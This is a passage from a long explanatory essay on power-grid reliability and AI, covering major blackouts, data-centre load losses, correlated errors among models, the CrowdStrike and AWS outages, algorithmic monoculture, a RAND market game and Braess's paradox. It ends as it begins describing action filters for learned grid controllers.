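Optimisers also tend to select for such errors. If a model rates 100 lines, some too high and some too low, the overrated lines appear to have spare capacity, so the optimiser loads them more heavily. The ratings of the busiest lines may then be mostly too high, even if the average error over all 100 lines is zero.

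Better prediction can add margin too. On a hot, windless afternoon, the true limit might fall to 95 MW, and the operator would need a model that follows the weather to know that 200 MW was unsafe. A more accurate model also needs a smaller allowance for error. Suppose a model predicts 120 MW with a standard deviation of 6 MW, and the operator plans for two standard deviations less, or 108 MW. If a better model halves the standard deviation, the planning figure rises to 114 MW and the safe total rises from 216 to 228 MW. The extra 12 MW adds margin only if the operator keeps some of it in reserve instead of selling it all.

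### North America, 14 August 2003

Three lines also failed at the start of the largest blackout in North American history. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) found that the Ohio utility FirstEnergy lost the 345-kilovolt lines between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m. because they touched overgrown trees. The lines were carrying 44, 88 and 93 percent of their rated power. Those ratings assumed clear space below the wires, so the trees had lowered the true limits, but the utility's software did not account for this.

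FirstEnergy's operators did not react because their alarm software had stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. Their screens did not show the failure, so the lack of alarms made conditions seem normal. The computers running the software later failed too. Technical staff restarted them but did not warn the operators that the alarms were still down. Neighbouring companies phoned to report trouble, but the operators gave these reports too little weight.

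The regional coordinator, Midwest ISO, should have provided a second check. It used a state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the grid from scattered measurements. While correcting a data problem, an analyst turned off the program's automatic runs and forgot to turn them back on. Further data problems kept the estimator from producing useful results for most of the afternoon.

As each large line failed, its power moved onto smaller ones, which began to fail in turn. At about 4:06 p.m. a fourth major line disconnected, although nothing had touched it, because its protective relay misidentified heavy current and low voltage as a short circuit. The failures then spread too fast for anyone to respond, and within about seven minutes the blackout had reached parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The inquiry concluded that cutting off at least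 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand might have prevented the blackout.

AI played no part. The relay followed fixed settings, and the alarm program was conventional software whose supplier, General Electric, traced the failure to a rare timing error in the code. But an AI assistant that summarises alarms could fail in much the same way today. If the alarm system stopped working, the assistant might take the lack of alarms to mean that all was well, unless it also checked for a regular test signal from the system.

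### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal began when voltage rose out of control, not with overloaded lines. Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current, and unlike frequency, it differs from place to place. Lightly loaded lines raise voltage, and power plants can lower it by absorbing reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work.

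The Spanish government published its inquiry in June 2025, and an expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published a factual report that October. Both describe power swinging back and forth across the grid in the half hour before the collapse. Operators calmed the swings partly by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but these steps also raised voltage.

Shortly after 12:30 p.m., generators in southern Spain began to disconnect, some because their protection systems had detected high voltage. Plants that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The loss of generation then pulled the frequency down, and automatic switches cut off customers to balance supply and demand. Cutting demand is the right response to a shortage of power, but it also tends to raise voltage. The grid collapsed about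 half a minute after the first large loss of generation.

According to the government's inquiry, the system operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled too few plants that could control voltage, and several of those it did schedule absorbed less reactive power than they should have. As with the overrated lines, the grid had less margin than planned. Some plants also appear to have disconnected too early. Red Eléctrica and the power companies blame each other.

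Neither report attributes any of this to AI. Many wind and solar plants followed a fixed rule that tied their reactive power to their output, so they could not respond to changes in voltage. A machine-learning forecast might have shown the day before that voltage control would be scarce.

### A model of two dependent networks

Blackouts also disable other networks, including some that the grid relies on. The best-known theory of this is in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010), which models a power network and a communication network with the same number of nodes, such as power stations and routers. Each node depends on a partner in the other network.

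A random share of the power nodes fails first, and their partners fail with them. Any node that has lost its connection to the largest remaining group in its own network also fails. That causes more partners to fail, and the process repeats until no further nodes drop out. For two networks with randomly placed links, the share x of nodes still working at the end satisfies:

x = p × (1 − e^(−kx))²

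Here p is the share of power nodes that survive the initial failure, and k is the average number of links per node within each network. An isolated network follows the same formula without the square.

The square makes the collapse sudden. If k is 4 and 35 percent of the power nodes fail at the start, about 46 percent of each network still works at the end. If 39 percent fail, both networks collapse completely. A single network that lost 39 percent of its nodes would keep about 54 percent working, and would shrink gradually as the initial damage grew.

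Buldyrev and colleagues drew on the Italian blackout of September 2003. They say failed power stations disabled communication nodes and caused more stations to fail. The official inquiry, however, traced the blackout mainly to the loss of lines between Switzerland and Italy.

Critics object more generally that electricity does not behave this way. An area that separates from the main grid can keep its power if it has enough generation of its own. The model also leaves out power flows, so it cannot reproduce the three-line cascade. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, compared the model with simulations that include both power flows and control during a cascade. In all but the most extreme version, closer links between the two networks made the grid less vulnerable, because communication helped contain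 the damage.

Much of the disagreement depends on what equipment does when its data link fails. Buldyrev and colleagues' model is a fair warning if the equipment stops, but the link does more good than harm if the equipment can keep running safely without it.

### How grids, telephones and data centres depend on each other

Most substations keep carrying power when they lose contact with the control room, so a telecoms failure alone may not cause a blackout. It matters more during recovery, when staff have to reconnect lines, plants and customers in a carefully chosen order. Mobile phone masts usually have batteries that last a few hours. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, many masts worked at first but stopped working during the afternoon.

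In a hypothetical recovery, a control room operates a remote switch through a phone mast with a four-hour battery, but the grid company takes five hours to get to that part of the grid. The battery is dead by then and can't recharge until the switch is closed, so a crew has to drive there and close it by hand. The crew's phones may have relied on the same mast. Grid companies can prevent this problem with private radio or fibre links and larger batteries.

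Data centres and the grid can also disrupt each other. Aggregators of batteries and car chargers, like taxi dispatchers, run their programs on distant servers that need electricity. Large data centres usually have backup generators, so a blackout seldom stops them at once. But the equipment that protects their computers from problems on the grid can itself disturb the grid.

### The Virginia data-centre losses

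At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that grid equipment correctly disconnected the line, then tried several times to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared. The fault had not cleared, and the local voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

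About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. Their computers can't tolerate even a short dip in voltage, so the centres switch to batteries or flywheels when one occurs. Many battery systems return to the grid almost immediately, but flywheel systems usually stay off until staff reconnect them. Some data centres also count the dips and, typically after three in a minute, move to backup power until someone switches them back. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW left the grid and did not return for hours.

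Of more than 200 data centres in the area, 60 disconnected, according to *MegaWatt Mayhem* (Enriquez-Contreras, Alam and colleagues, 2025). The surplus of generation raised the frequency to only 60.047 hertz because the eastern North American grid is so large. A loss of about 1,600 MW of demand on the smaller Texas grid had raised the frequency there to 60.235 hertz, five times as far from the normal 60 hertz.

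A simple counting rule caused the loss, not a learned system. The rule worked as its designers intended at dozens of sites exposed to the same dips, much as Germany's rooftop solar panels would all have switched off at 50.2 hertz. AI was relevant mainly as a source of electricity demand, and perhaps a minor one. Enriquez-Contreras and colleagues cite an estimate that AI accounted for 14 percent of data-centre work.

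A much larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, the regional system operator, a mechanical failure put a 230-kilovolt line out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The second disconnection resembles the feedback in Spain, where equipment that disconnected because of high voltage pushed the voltage higher.

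PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW, or almost 4 percent. The two waves add up to slightly more than that, perhaps because some demand returned or rose elsewhere. Operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, and customers elsewhere saw no serious effects. But a grid can pass the N-1 test for every line and still be unprepared for a sudden drop in demand like this if the test assumes that customers stay connected when a line fails.

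### NERC's alert and the missing 77 percent

To include such losses in their tests, planners need to know how each data centre will react to a fault. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC evaluated 33,282 MW of data-centre load already in operation, and that grid models could not predict how 25,504 MW of it, or 77 percent, would behave in a disturbance. Planners therefore could not tell how much of that load would disconnect.

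That figure comes from NERC's report on an alert it issued in September 2025. The findings led NERC to issue another alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, dated 4 May 2026. This later alert is at the highest of three levels and required approval from NERC's board (Lauby, 2026, *NERC Large Load Actions*).

The alert lists seven essential actions for grid companies. The companies should collect each data centre's protection settings, including the voltages at which it disconnects and reconnects, and model its computers separately from its cooling. They should study faults that could cause many data centres to disconnect at once, and install recorders that show what each site does during a disturbance. They should also review a site again if its use changes, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training. Companies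 had to report back by 3 August but did not have to carry out the actions.

The recorders may be especially useful because a learned model can only make up for missing settings if it has examples to learn from, and until now few sites have recorded their behaviour in enough detail.

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told SAN that NERC's guidance should not single out one industry and should respect the limits of the equipment. Data centres have good reason to protect their computers, but Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, argued after the July loss that they were disconnecting too early, because the grid had cleared the fault normally.

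Binding rules are coming, but the first will not solve this problem. Six days before the July loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit initial standards by the end of 2026. These passed their final ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). PJM does not expect requirements for ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance, until 2027. In November it asked FERC to approve its own ride-through provisions (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*).

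### Swings from AI training

AI training could create a different problem while data centres are still connected to the grid. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026), in *From Barrier to Bridge*, point out that training a large model uses tens of thousands of processors working in step. When they all pause, for instance to save progress, a site's demand can change by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. An ordinary data centre serves millions of independent users, so its demand changes much more smoothly.

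NERC's review traces the 2024 loss in Virginia to voltage dips and protective controls, not to anything the computers were calculating. It therefore doesn't support Bashir and colleagues' claim that the loss was the first officially documented case of such a swing on the scale of a grid. Enriquez-Contreras and colleagues cite better evidence on a smaller scale, from a 50 MW data centre whose demand rose by 24 MW in about 0.3 seconds.

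The same equipment could also help the grid. Bashir and colleagues note that data centres already have large batteries and software that can delay jobs, and could use them to smooth their demand if they agreed with grid operators on how to coordinate.

### Training a program to stop a cascade

Researchers have also tried to use reinforcement learning to stop a cascade after it has begun. One method is to disconnect a healthy line, which can reduce the load on others.

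In an invented example, a power plant sends 200 MW to a city by a northern and a southern route. Each route has two lines, joined at a substation, and each line can carry up to 110 MW. A fifth line between the two substations carries 40 MW from north to south, so the first northern line and the second southern line each carry 120 MW, which is over their limit, while the other two carry 80 MW. If the first northern line trips, all 200 MW has to leave the plant by the southern route, which then fails as well. If the operator switches off the connecting line before this happens, each route carries 100 MW, which is within the limit, and the cascade doesn't start.

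In *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) trained programs to find such actions on two standard test grids, with 14 and 118 buses. After each round of failures, the program could disconnect one line or do nothing. In the simulator, a line's probability of tripping rose steadily from 0 at 100 percent of its load limit to 1 at 150 percent. The program first learned to do nothing in every situation, then learned through further training when to act. A small penalty discouraged unnecessary switching.

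Zhou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated cascades on each grid with and without the program, and it reduced the overall damage on both. On the larger grid, it clearly reduced the number of failure rounds and lost lines, but only slightly reduced the amount of demand cut off. They show these results as curves and give no average reduction. They compare the program only with doing nothing, so the test does not show whether it would beat a conventional optimiser.

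The weak result for customers is largely due to the reward. The reward fell by almost one point when the grid lost a line, but by only a tenth of a point when a tenth of all demand was cut off in one step. Training on this reward therefore favors saving a line over keeping customers supplied. Changing the weights or letting the program adjust generation might help.

The method also needs time. Zhou and colleagues rely on evidence that rounds of failures on real grids typically come 10 to 20 minutes apart. That roughly fits the first hour of the 2003 blackout, but not its last seven minutes or the half minute in Spain and Portugal. They recommend a quick simulation to check each action before it takes effect. Both the program and the simulation would need accurate data on which lines were still in service, which neither the utility nor its coordinator had in Ohio in 2003.

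## Dependence on one model, and interaction between several

During the 2003 blackout in Ohio, the utility's alarms and the regional coordinator's state estimator failed on the same afternoon for unrelated reasons. Coincidences like this are rare. Two systems are much more likely to fail together if they rely on the same software, data or supplier. Systems with nothing in common can also cause trouble when each works properly, because each reacts to what the others do.

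### What operators can share

Two grid operators that buy forecasts from the same company probably use the same model. Operators with different models may still have trained them on the same data, receive updates through the same channel or run them on the same cloud host, a company that rents out computers. A second model protects against some of these shared faults but not others:

| What operators share | What a fault does | Would a second model help? |
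|---|---|---|
| Model | Every copy makes the same mistake in the same conditions | Yes |
| Training data | Different models have the same gaps, such as no example of a lockdown | Only if it learned from other data |
| Update channel | A bad release reaches every site within minutes or hours | Only if its updates arrive another way |
| Cloud host | Every program stops, even if none has an error | Only if it runs somewhere else |

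An operator that subscribes to an online forecasting service may share all four with the service's other customers. In the ransomware attack on Blue Yonder, a shared host failed. The cause of the Wuhan taxi stoppage is still unknown, so it is unclear which row, if any, it belongs in.

### The arithmetic of common causes

Suppose a grid operator uses two forecasting models, and each fails badly on 1 stress day in 100, such as a day of extreme heat. If the failures are independent, both models fail on the same day once in 10,000 stress days. Now suppose that a fifth of each model's failures have a shared cause, such as a wrong weather forecast that both models use. Reliability engineers estimate the chance of a joint failure with the beta-factor model:

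P = βp + ((1 − β) × p)²

Here p is the probability that one model fails, and β is the share of its failures that also affect the other. The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers days when both models fail separately. With p at 0.01 and β at 0.2, P is 0.002 + 0.000064, so both models fail on about one stress day in 485.

The two models are therefore about 20 times as likely to fail together as the operator would expect if it assumed their failures were independent. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so adding a third model that is also exposed to it hardly helps. All three would fail together on about one in 500 stress days, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent. Halving the share of failures that have a shared cause would help far more, reducing joint failures of the original pair to about one in 925 stress days.

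A grid with ten stress days a year would have a joint failure about once in 48 years with the shared cause, and once in 1,000 years without it. A few years of good results can't show which rate applies, so the operator has to look for shared causes directly, for example by checking where each model gets its weather data.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Buying models from different developers does not guarantee that their errors are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this using hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether they had chosen the same wrong answer.

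When two models on a Stanford leaderboard of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random guesses. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. But one model from Google and another from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

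These percentages measure how often comparing two models' answers would miss the failure when both are wrong. They don't measure how often two models fail together, so they are not values of β. Suppose a control room runs two assistants and investigates whenever they disagree. If their errors matched as often as on the Stanford leaderboard, staff would get no warning in 60 percent of the cases where both were wrong.

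More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This may be because better models no longer make mistakes on easy questions, which tend to differ from model to model, but still fail on the same hard ones. If the pattern holds, improving two models could make each a worse check on the other.

Kim and colleagues found a related problem when one model graded another's answers. The grading model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. A utility that used one language model to check another's summary of an alarm could have the same problem.

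Some of the measured agreement between models on wrong answers may come from flaws in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of the models it tested got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, which the paper attributes to a flawed test.

Neither paper covers electricity forecasting, where models predict quantities instead of choosing from a list. Forecasting models could share more errors than language models, because they often use the same weather forecast, or fewer, because engineers can build them on quite different principles. On 22 May 2024, for example, Hydro-Québec's older statistical model and its neural network disagreed enough to show that one of them was wrong.

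### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best evidence on shared update channels comes from conventional software. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, a program that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a routine update to the detection rules in its Falcon software, and Windows computers that received it began to crash (CrowdStrike, 2024). The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its report as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024). By then, the update had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to an estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

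CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between two parts of the program. Since February, one part had expected 21 pieces of information about certain events, while the other supplied only 20. This caused no trouble at first because every rule accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never read it. Then one of the new rules required a specific value. The program looked for it beyond the end of the list, in memory it should not have read, and Windows crashed.

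CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because they too accepted any value for the 21st item. The program that checked new rules before release was written on the wrong assumption that all 21 items would be available. Falcon also contains machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike describes the faulty rules as "separate and distinct" from them.

The 8.5 million devices were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to organisations that provide critical services. The failure disrupted flights, banks and media companies around the world, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune (2024). SupplyChainBrain's *Worldwide Transportation Chaos After Widespread Software Crash* reports that every flight at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport was late or cancelled. A cargo system shared by Felixstowe, Tilbury and three other British ports also went down, so a port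 could lose a service even if none of its own computers ran CrowdStrike.

Power grids were almost unaffected. *Lessons Learned for Responsible Use of Cloud in the Cirrus Project* (Stolworthy, Morgan and Stewart, 2024) reports that no electric utility suffered a physical impact and that few had problems even with their office computers. Two large US system operators told Public Power Current that their grids were running normally. Utilities usually keep control systems on separate networks from office computers, which probably helped. A control room that relied on an online AI service would lose some of that separation.

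CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of computers first, then to larger and larger groups. If the first group had contained 1 percent of the affected devices, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Gradual release works well for faults that appear immediately, but a demand model that makes large errors only in heatwaves could pass every stage in April and then fail everywhere in July.

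### The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

A shared host can fail even when its owner has installed backups. Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, started a disruption that lasted about 14 and a half hours. The disruption affected Amazon's own video streaming and the messaging service Signal, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

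The problem started in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program draws up lists of addresses and a second puts them into use. For safety, three copies of the second program run independently in separate locations.

One copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but then fell behind while applying it. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer list. Just as that copy began deleting outdated lists, the slow copy replaced the new list with its old one, because its earlier check was now out of date. The other copy then deleted the old list, which left DynamoDB's address record empty. The automation could not repair the record, so staff had to do it by hand.

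AWS ran three copies of the software so that it could survive losing one location, but all three contained the same timing error. The error could take effect only when two copies interfered with each other, so the redundancy contributed to the failure. AWS describes the software as ordinary automation, and the error resembles the one in FirstEnergy's alarm software in 2003.

Staff restored the addresses in less than three hours, but full recovery took almost 12 more hours. A system that tracks AWS's servers had to re-register so many at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, and the backlog stopped shrinking. Engineers had to limit new work and restart some of the machines. Later, automatic health checks repeatedly removed working equipment from service because newly started servers did not yet have their network connections.

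The outage also exposed dependencies that customers could hardly have known about. Some users of Redshift, an AWS data service, could not run queries in any AWS region because a defect made the service contact Northern Virginia to identify them. AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because the system that supplied account information returned incorrect data. The site's designers had prepared only for that system failing to respond.

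Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies, although they were temporarily out of sync with Northern Virginia. A grid operator or taxi company could set up a similar backup, but the Redshift defect shows that it would have to test whether the second region works without the first.

### How a shared algorithm can do harm without a fault

Researchers call widespread reliance on a single algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after farms where one disease can destroy the only crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can make decisions worse even when nothing goes wrong. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and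 each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

An example with invented numbers shows how the harm arises. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, one of whom is outstanding. A firm's own ranking puts her first 70 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 10 percent. The algorithm is better, ranking her first 74 percent of the time, second 18 percent and last 8 percent. If both firms use the algorithm, neither hires her in the 8 percent of cases where it ranks her last.

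If each firm makes its own ranking, the one that hires first passes her over 30 percent of the time. When that happens, the other firm misses her 20 percent of the time, either because it ranks her last or because it ranks her second behind the one rival still available. Both firms therefore miss her in 6 percent of cases. The second firm's independent ranking gives her another chance, which more than makes up for that ranking's lower accuracy.

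Both firms still have a reason to use the algorithm. If both use their own rankings, each has a 47 percent chance of hiring her. If only one switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to about 49 percent and its rival's falls to about 45. The rival then does better by switching too, which leaves both with 46 percent.

The harm in this example is small, and later work suggests that this is typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that such a hiring market can lose and concludes that monoculture does not seem to gravely threaten its overall welfare.

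This mechanism could also affect hauliers who use the same program to choose loads, because only one of them can take each load. It does not apply to two grid operators forecasting demand in different regions, since one operator can use a good forecast without stopping the other from doing so. Their main risk from sharing a model is that the same fault could affect them both.

### The case for one well-tested system

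A shared system may also fail less often, because its users can combine their testing. Suppose ten regions can run 3,000 simulated stress days in total. If they test one shared model on all 3,000 days without a failure, they can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such days. If each region tests its own model on 300 days without a failure, it can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

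If those two limits are the true rates, an average of 0.1 regions fail per stress day with ten separate models, and 0.01 with one shared model. But when the shared model fails, all ten regions fail together.

The better choice depends on how much worse it is for regions to fail together. If a failure does the same damage whether or not other regions fail, the shared model is clearly better. But a region short of power can often buy it from its neighbours, though not when they are short too. If the damage grows with the square of the number of regions that fail, the average damage per stress day is 0.109 units with separate, independent models and 0.1 with the shared one, so the two choices are almost equal. If damage rises any more steeply, separate models are better.

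Those figures assume that the ten models fail independently, but evidence from language models gives some reason to doubt this. If failures are correlated, the case for sharing one model is stronger, because operators would be paying for separate models that tend to fail together.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a different argument for sharing. They point out that a single system can be an ensemble, which averages the results of many models. They simulated a market with 1,000 job candidates and compared an ensemble with independent judgements by each firm and with one ordinary shared algorithm. The ensemble chose the best candidates because every decision used all the firms' information. The independent firms were close behind, and the ordinary shared algorithm was further back.

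For a demand forecast, the benefit of averaging depends on how closely the models' errors are related. If n models each have errors with standard deviation s, and the correlation between any two is r, the standard deviation of the average is:

s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r)

If the errors of five models are independent and each has a standard deviation of 300 MW, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 134 MW. If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.5, that figure rises to about 232 MW, and adding more such models cannot bring it below about 212 MW.

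An ensemble also costs more to build and maintain, and Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether it would be practical. It protects against a weakness in one model, but not against a bad update to the program that combines the models or the loss of the cloud host they all run on.

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it may discourage exploration. If a route-planning program records several slow journeys on a new road because of temporary roadworks, it may stop sending drivers there and never record that the road is faster once the works end. Several programs with separate records are less likely to all stop using the road. In simulations where users repeatedly chose whichever of two options had done better so far, several groups with separate records were collectively more likely to identify the better option than one group that shared all its records.

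Most of this research concerns hiring, where the number of jobs determines how many candidates go without one. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people are left without work however the firms rank them. Grid failures have no such limit, because all operators can fail on the same day. The hiring results are therefore most useful for judging ordinary performance, and much less useful for judging the risk of a widespread blackout.

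### RAND's game with AI-equipped operators

Using different systems avoids some shared failures, but the systems still have to work alongside one another. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied this for RAND in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, using a simplified electricity market. The players include generators, which decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which decide how much to take for their customers.

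The researchers adapted the game from earlier work by other authors. Each generator tries to maximise a score:

score = −(aP² + bP) − λ × |demand + losses − generation|

P is the power it produces, and a and b set its costs. The last term penalizes any imbalance across the whole grid, and λ is large enough that no player can ignore the penalty. Aggregators benefit from the power they take and face the same penalty. The researchers judged the system by its total benefits minus total costs and the imbalance penalty.

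At each step, the program picks one player at random to change its output or demand, unless a simulated communication failure has cut that player off. The player chooses using the same softmax formula as the grid-switching programs, so it occasionally takes a bad option.

The researchers represented AI in several ways. In the most important one, players with AI could choose any possible level of output or demand, while players without it could choose only levels close to their current one. The researchers reasoned that AI can evaluate more options than a person can, and that people tend to avoid large changes.

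The researchers gave AI to one generator and one aggregator, then to three, six, ten and twelve of each. They also gave it to six generators and no aggregators, and to six aggregators and no generators. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting.

With one AI-equipped player of each type, the system improved slowly towards its best level, a total score near zero. With three of each, it reached that level faster and stayed fairly stable. With six or more of each, it improved faster still, but some runs then fell towards a much worse equilibrium, with a score of about −4.5 million, and this happened in more runs as the number of AI-equipped players increased.

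A wide choice can be harmful because it allows mistakes that other players need many turns to correct. Suppose a generator mistakenly cuts its output from 500 MW to 200 MW, and the other players can each change theirs by only 20 MW at a turn. Correcting the error takes at least 15 turns, and some of those turns may go to players who are already at their limits or who make mistakes of their own. If the first generator had also been limited to changes of 20 MW, the next player could have corrected its mistake in a single turn. Tapia and colleagues suggest that players without AI stabilised the system in this way, because their mistakes were small.

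To test this, the researchers limited the AI-equipped players to options near their current level and left their other advantages in place. The runs became stable, but the score settled at about −970,000. That was much better than the bad equilibrium but well below the average of about −15,000 with only one AI-equipped player of each type. The researchers think a somewhat wider range of options might have improved the score. The scores don't translate directly into money or megawatts, so they show the direction of the trade-off but not its size on a real grid.

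### How much the game shows about AI

In this game, "AI" means a longer list of options, not a learned model. In the unmodified game, every player has the full list, and most runs that began to slip from the best level also ended in the bad equilibrium. The result is therefore about what happens when many players can make large mistakes, whether or not they use AI.

The other uses of AI did not cause the same decline. In those versions, AI-equipped players took turns more often, were half as likely to lose communication, or were more likely to choose the best option. The researchers tested each advantage separately, so players in the harmful version had more options but made mistakes at the same rate. Real AI systems that considered more options might also make fewer errors.

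RAND published the study as a working paper, without formal peer review. The researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the original game. They found the same poor equilibrium, but also a much better level that was not in the original work. They don't know whether the difference came from different starting conditions, different settings or something else.

The game also has no power lines that can overload and no system operator to coordinate the players. The researchers acknowledge that a central authority might be able to return the system to its best level by changing several players' decisions at once. Real grids have system operators partly for this reason, and they also have reserves that act within seconds.

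A later RAND article describes the runs as simulations of "a working power grid", which overstates how realistic they were. The article also says that operators without AI struggled to understand and respond to unexpected moves by operators with AI. But in the working paper, the players do not try to understand each other, and those without AI are the main source of stability.

### Braess's paradox

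In RAND's game, individual choices can leave everyone worse off even if nobody makes a mistake. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that this can happen on a road network, and that adding a road can make every journey slower.

In the standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by a northern or a southern route. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and every journey takes 65 minutes.

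The government then joins the midpoints of the two routes with a link that takes no time to cross. A driver can now use the first narrow road, cross the link and finish on the second narrow road. The first driver to try this needs only 40 minutes, so others follow. Once all 4,000 do it, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and every journey takes 80. No driver can save time by switching back, because either original route would now take 85 minutes.

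The link would shorten the average journey slightly if few enough drivers used it. If 500 drivers crossed it and the rest split evenly between the original routes, the average would fall to 64.7 minutes. But those 500 would need only 45 minutes while everyone else needed 67.5, so more drivers would want to cross.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare their hiring result to this paradox, because in both cases a better option for each individual makes the group worse off. A similar effect can occur in a power grid without anyone choosing a route. In the earlier example of two power routes to a city, a line connecting them overloaded both, and switching that line off solved the problem.

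Real roads provide weaker evidence. When New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, traffic flowed better than expected, and the case is often used to illustrate the paradox. But the closure lasted a single Sunday, and people may have changed their plans because of it. Proving the paradox on a real network would require knowing how each driver would have travelled if the road had stayed open.

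### Navigation apps

Navigation apps make the assumptions behind Braess's example more realistic. Without an app, many drivers would never discover a small link road, or would stay on their usual route out of habit. An app that offers each driver the quickest route moves traffic towards the point where nobody can save time by switching. On many networks that is an improvement, but in Braess's example traffic settles sooner into the pattern where all 4,000 drivers take 80 minutes.

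Shared information can also send too many drivers onto the same road, even when there is no link between the two roads they can choose from. Suppose 1,000 drivers set out every ten minutes, and each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers in the group who choose it. An even split gives everyone a 20-minute journey. If 600 happen to choose the first road, it takes 22 minutes and the second takes 18. An app that relies on those times then sends the next 1,000 drivers to the second road, which takes them 30 minutes. The group after that is sent to the first road and also takes 30 minutes.

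If only 200 drivers in each group used the app and the other 800 split evenly, the average journey would take 20.4 minutes, so the app would do little harm. The app causes trouble only when enough people follow it, as with the chargers that could all pick the same cheap hour. Real apps can avoid the largest swings by using live data and predicting how traffic will change.

The clearest real-world evidence concerns where navigation apps send traffic, not how they affect journey times. Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed dozens of side streets to non-residents at rush hour in 2018 because apps were sending bridge traffic through them. Drivers who took those streets may well have saved time, while residents had more noise and blocked driveways. This shows that the apps harmed residents, but not that they made the average journey longer. To measure that,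 researchers would have to compare similar days with and without app guidance across a whole region, and few cities could arrange such a test.

An app that most drivers used could, in principle, prevent the congestion it helps to cause by sending exactly 500 drivers across Braess's link and keeping the rest on the original routes. Several competing apps could not do this without cooperating. But if one app did this, most of its users would travel for 67.5 minutes while a 45-minute route was available, and they would soon switch to a rival app that showed them the faster route.

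## Safeguards, human takeover and rules

Nobody can test a machine-learning system in every situation it will encounter, so engineers add safeguards to limit the damage from a bad decision. Each safeguard has a drawback, such as unused line capacity, slower updates or staff who have little to do on a normal day.

### Action filters

On a grid, an action filter usually checks a learned controller's commands by simulating them first. In Malik's Grid2Op experiments, the learned program proposes an action, and the filter calculates how much power every line would carry afterwards. It then finds the highest loading:

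L = the largest value of (flow / limit) on any line

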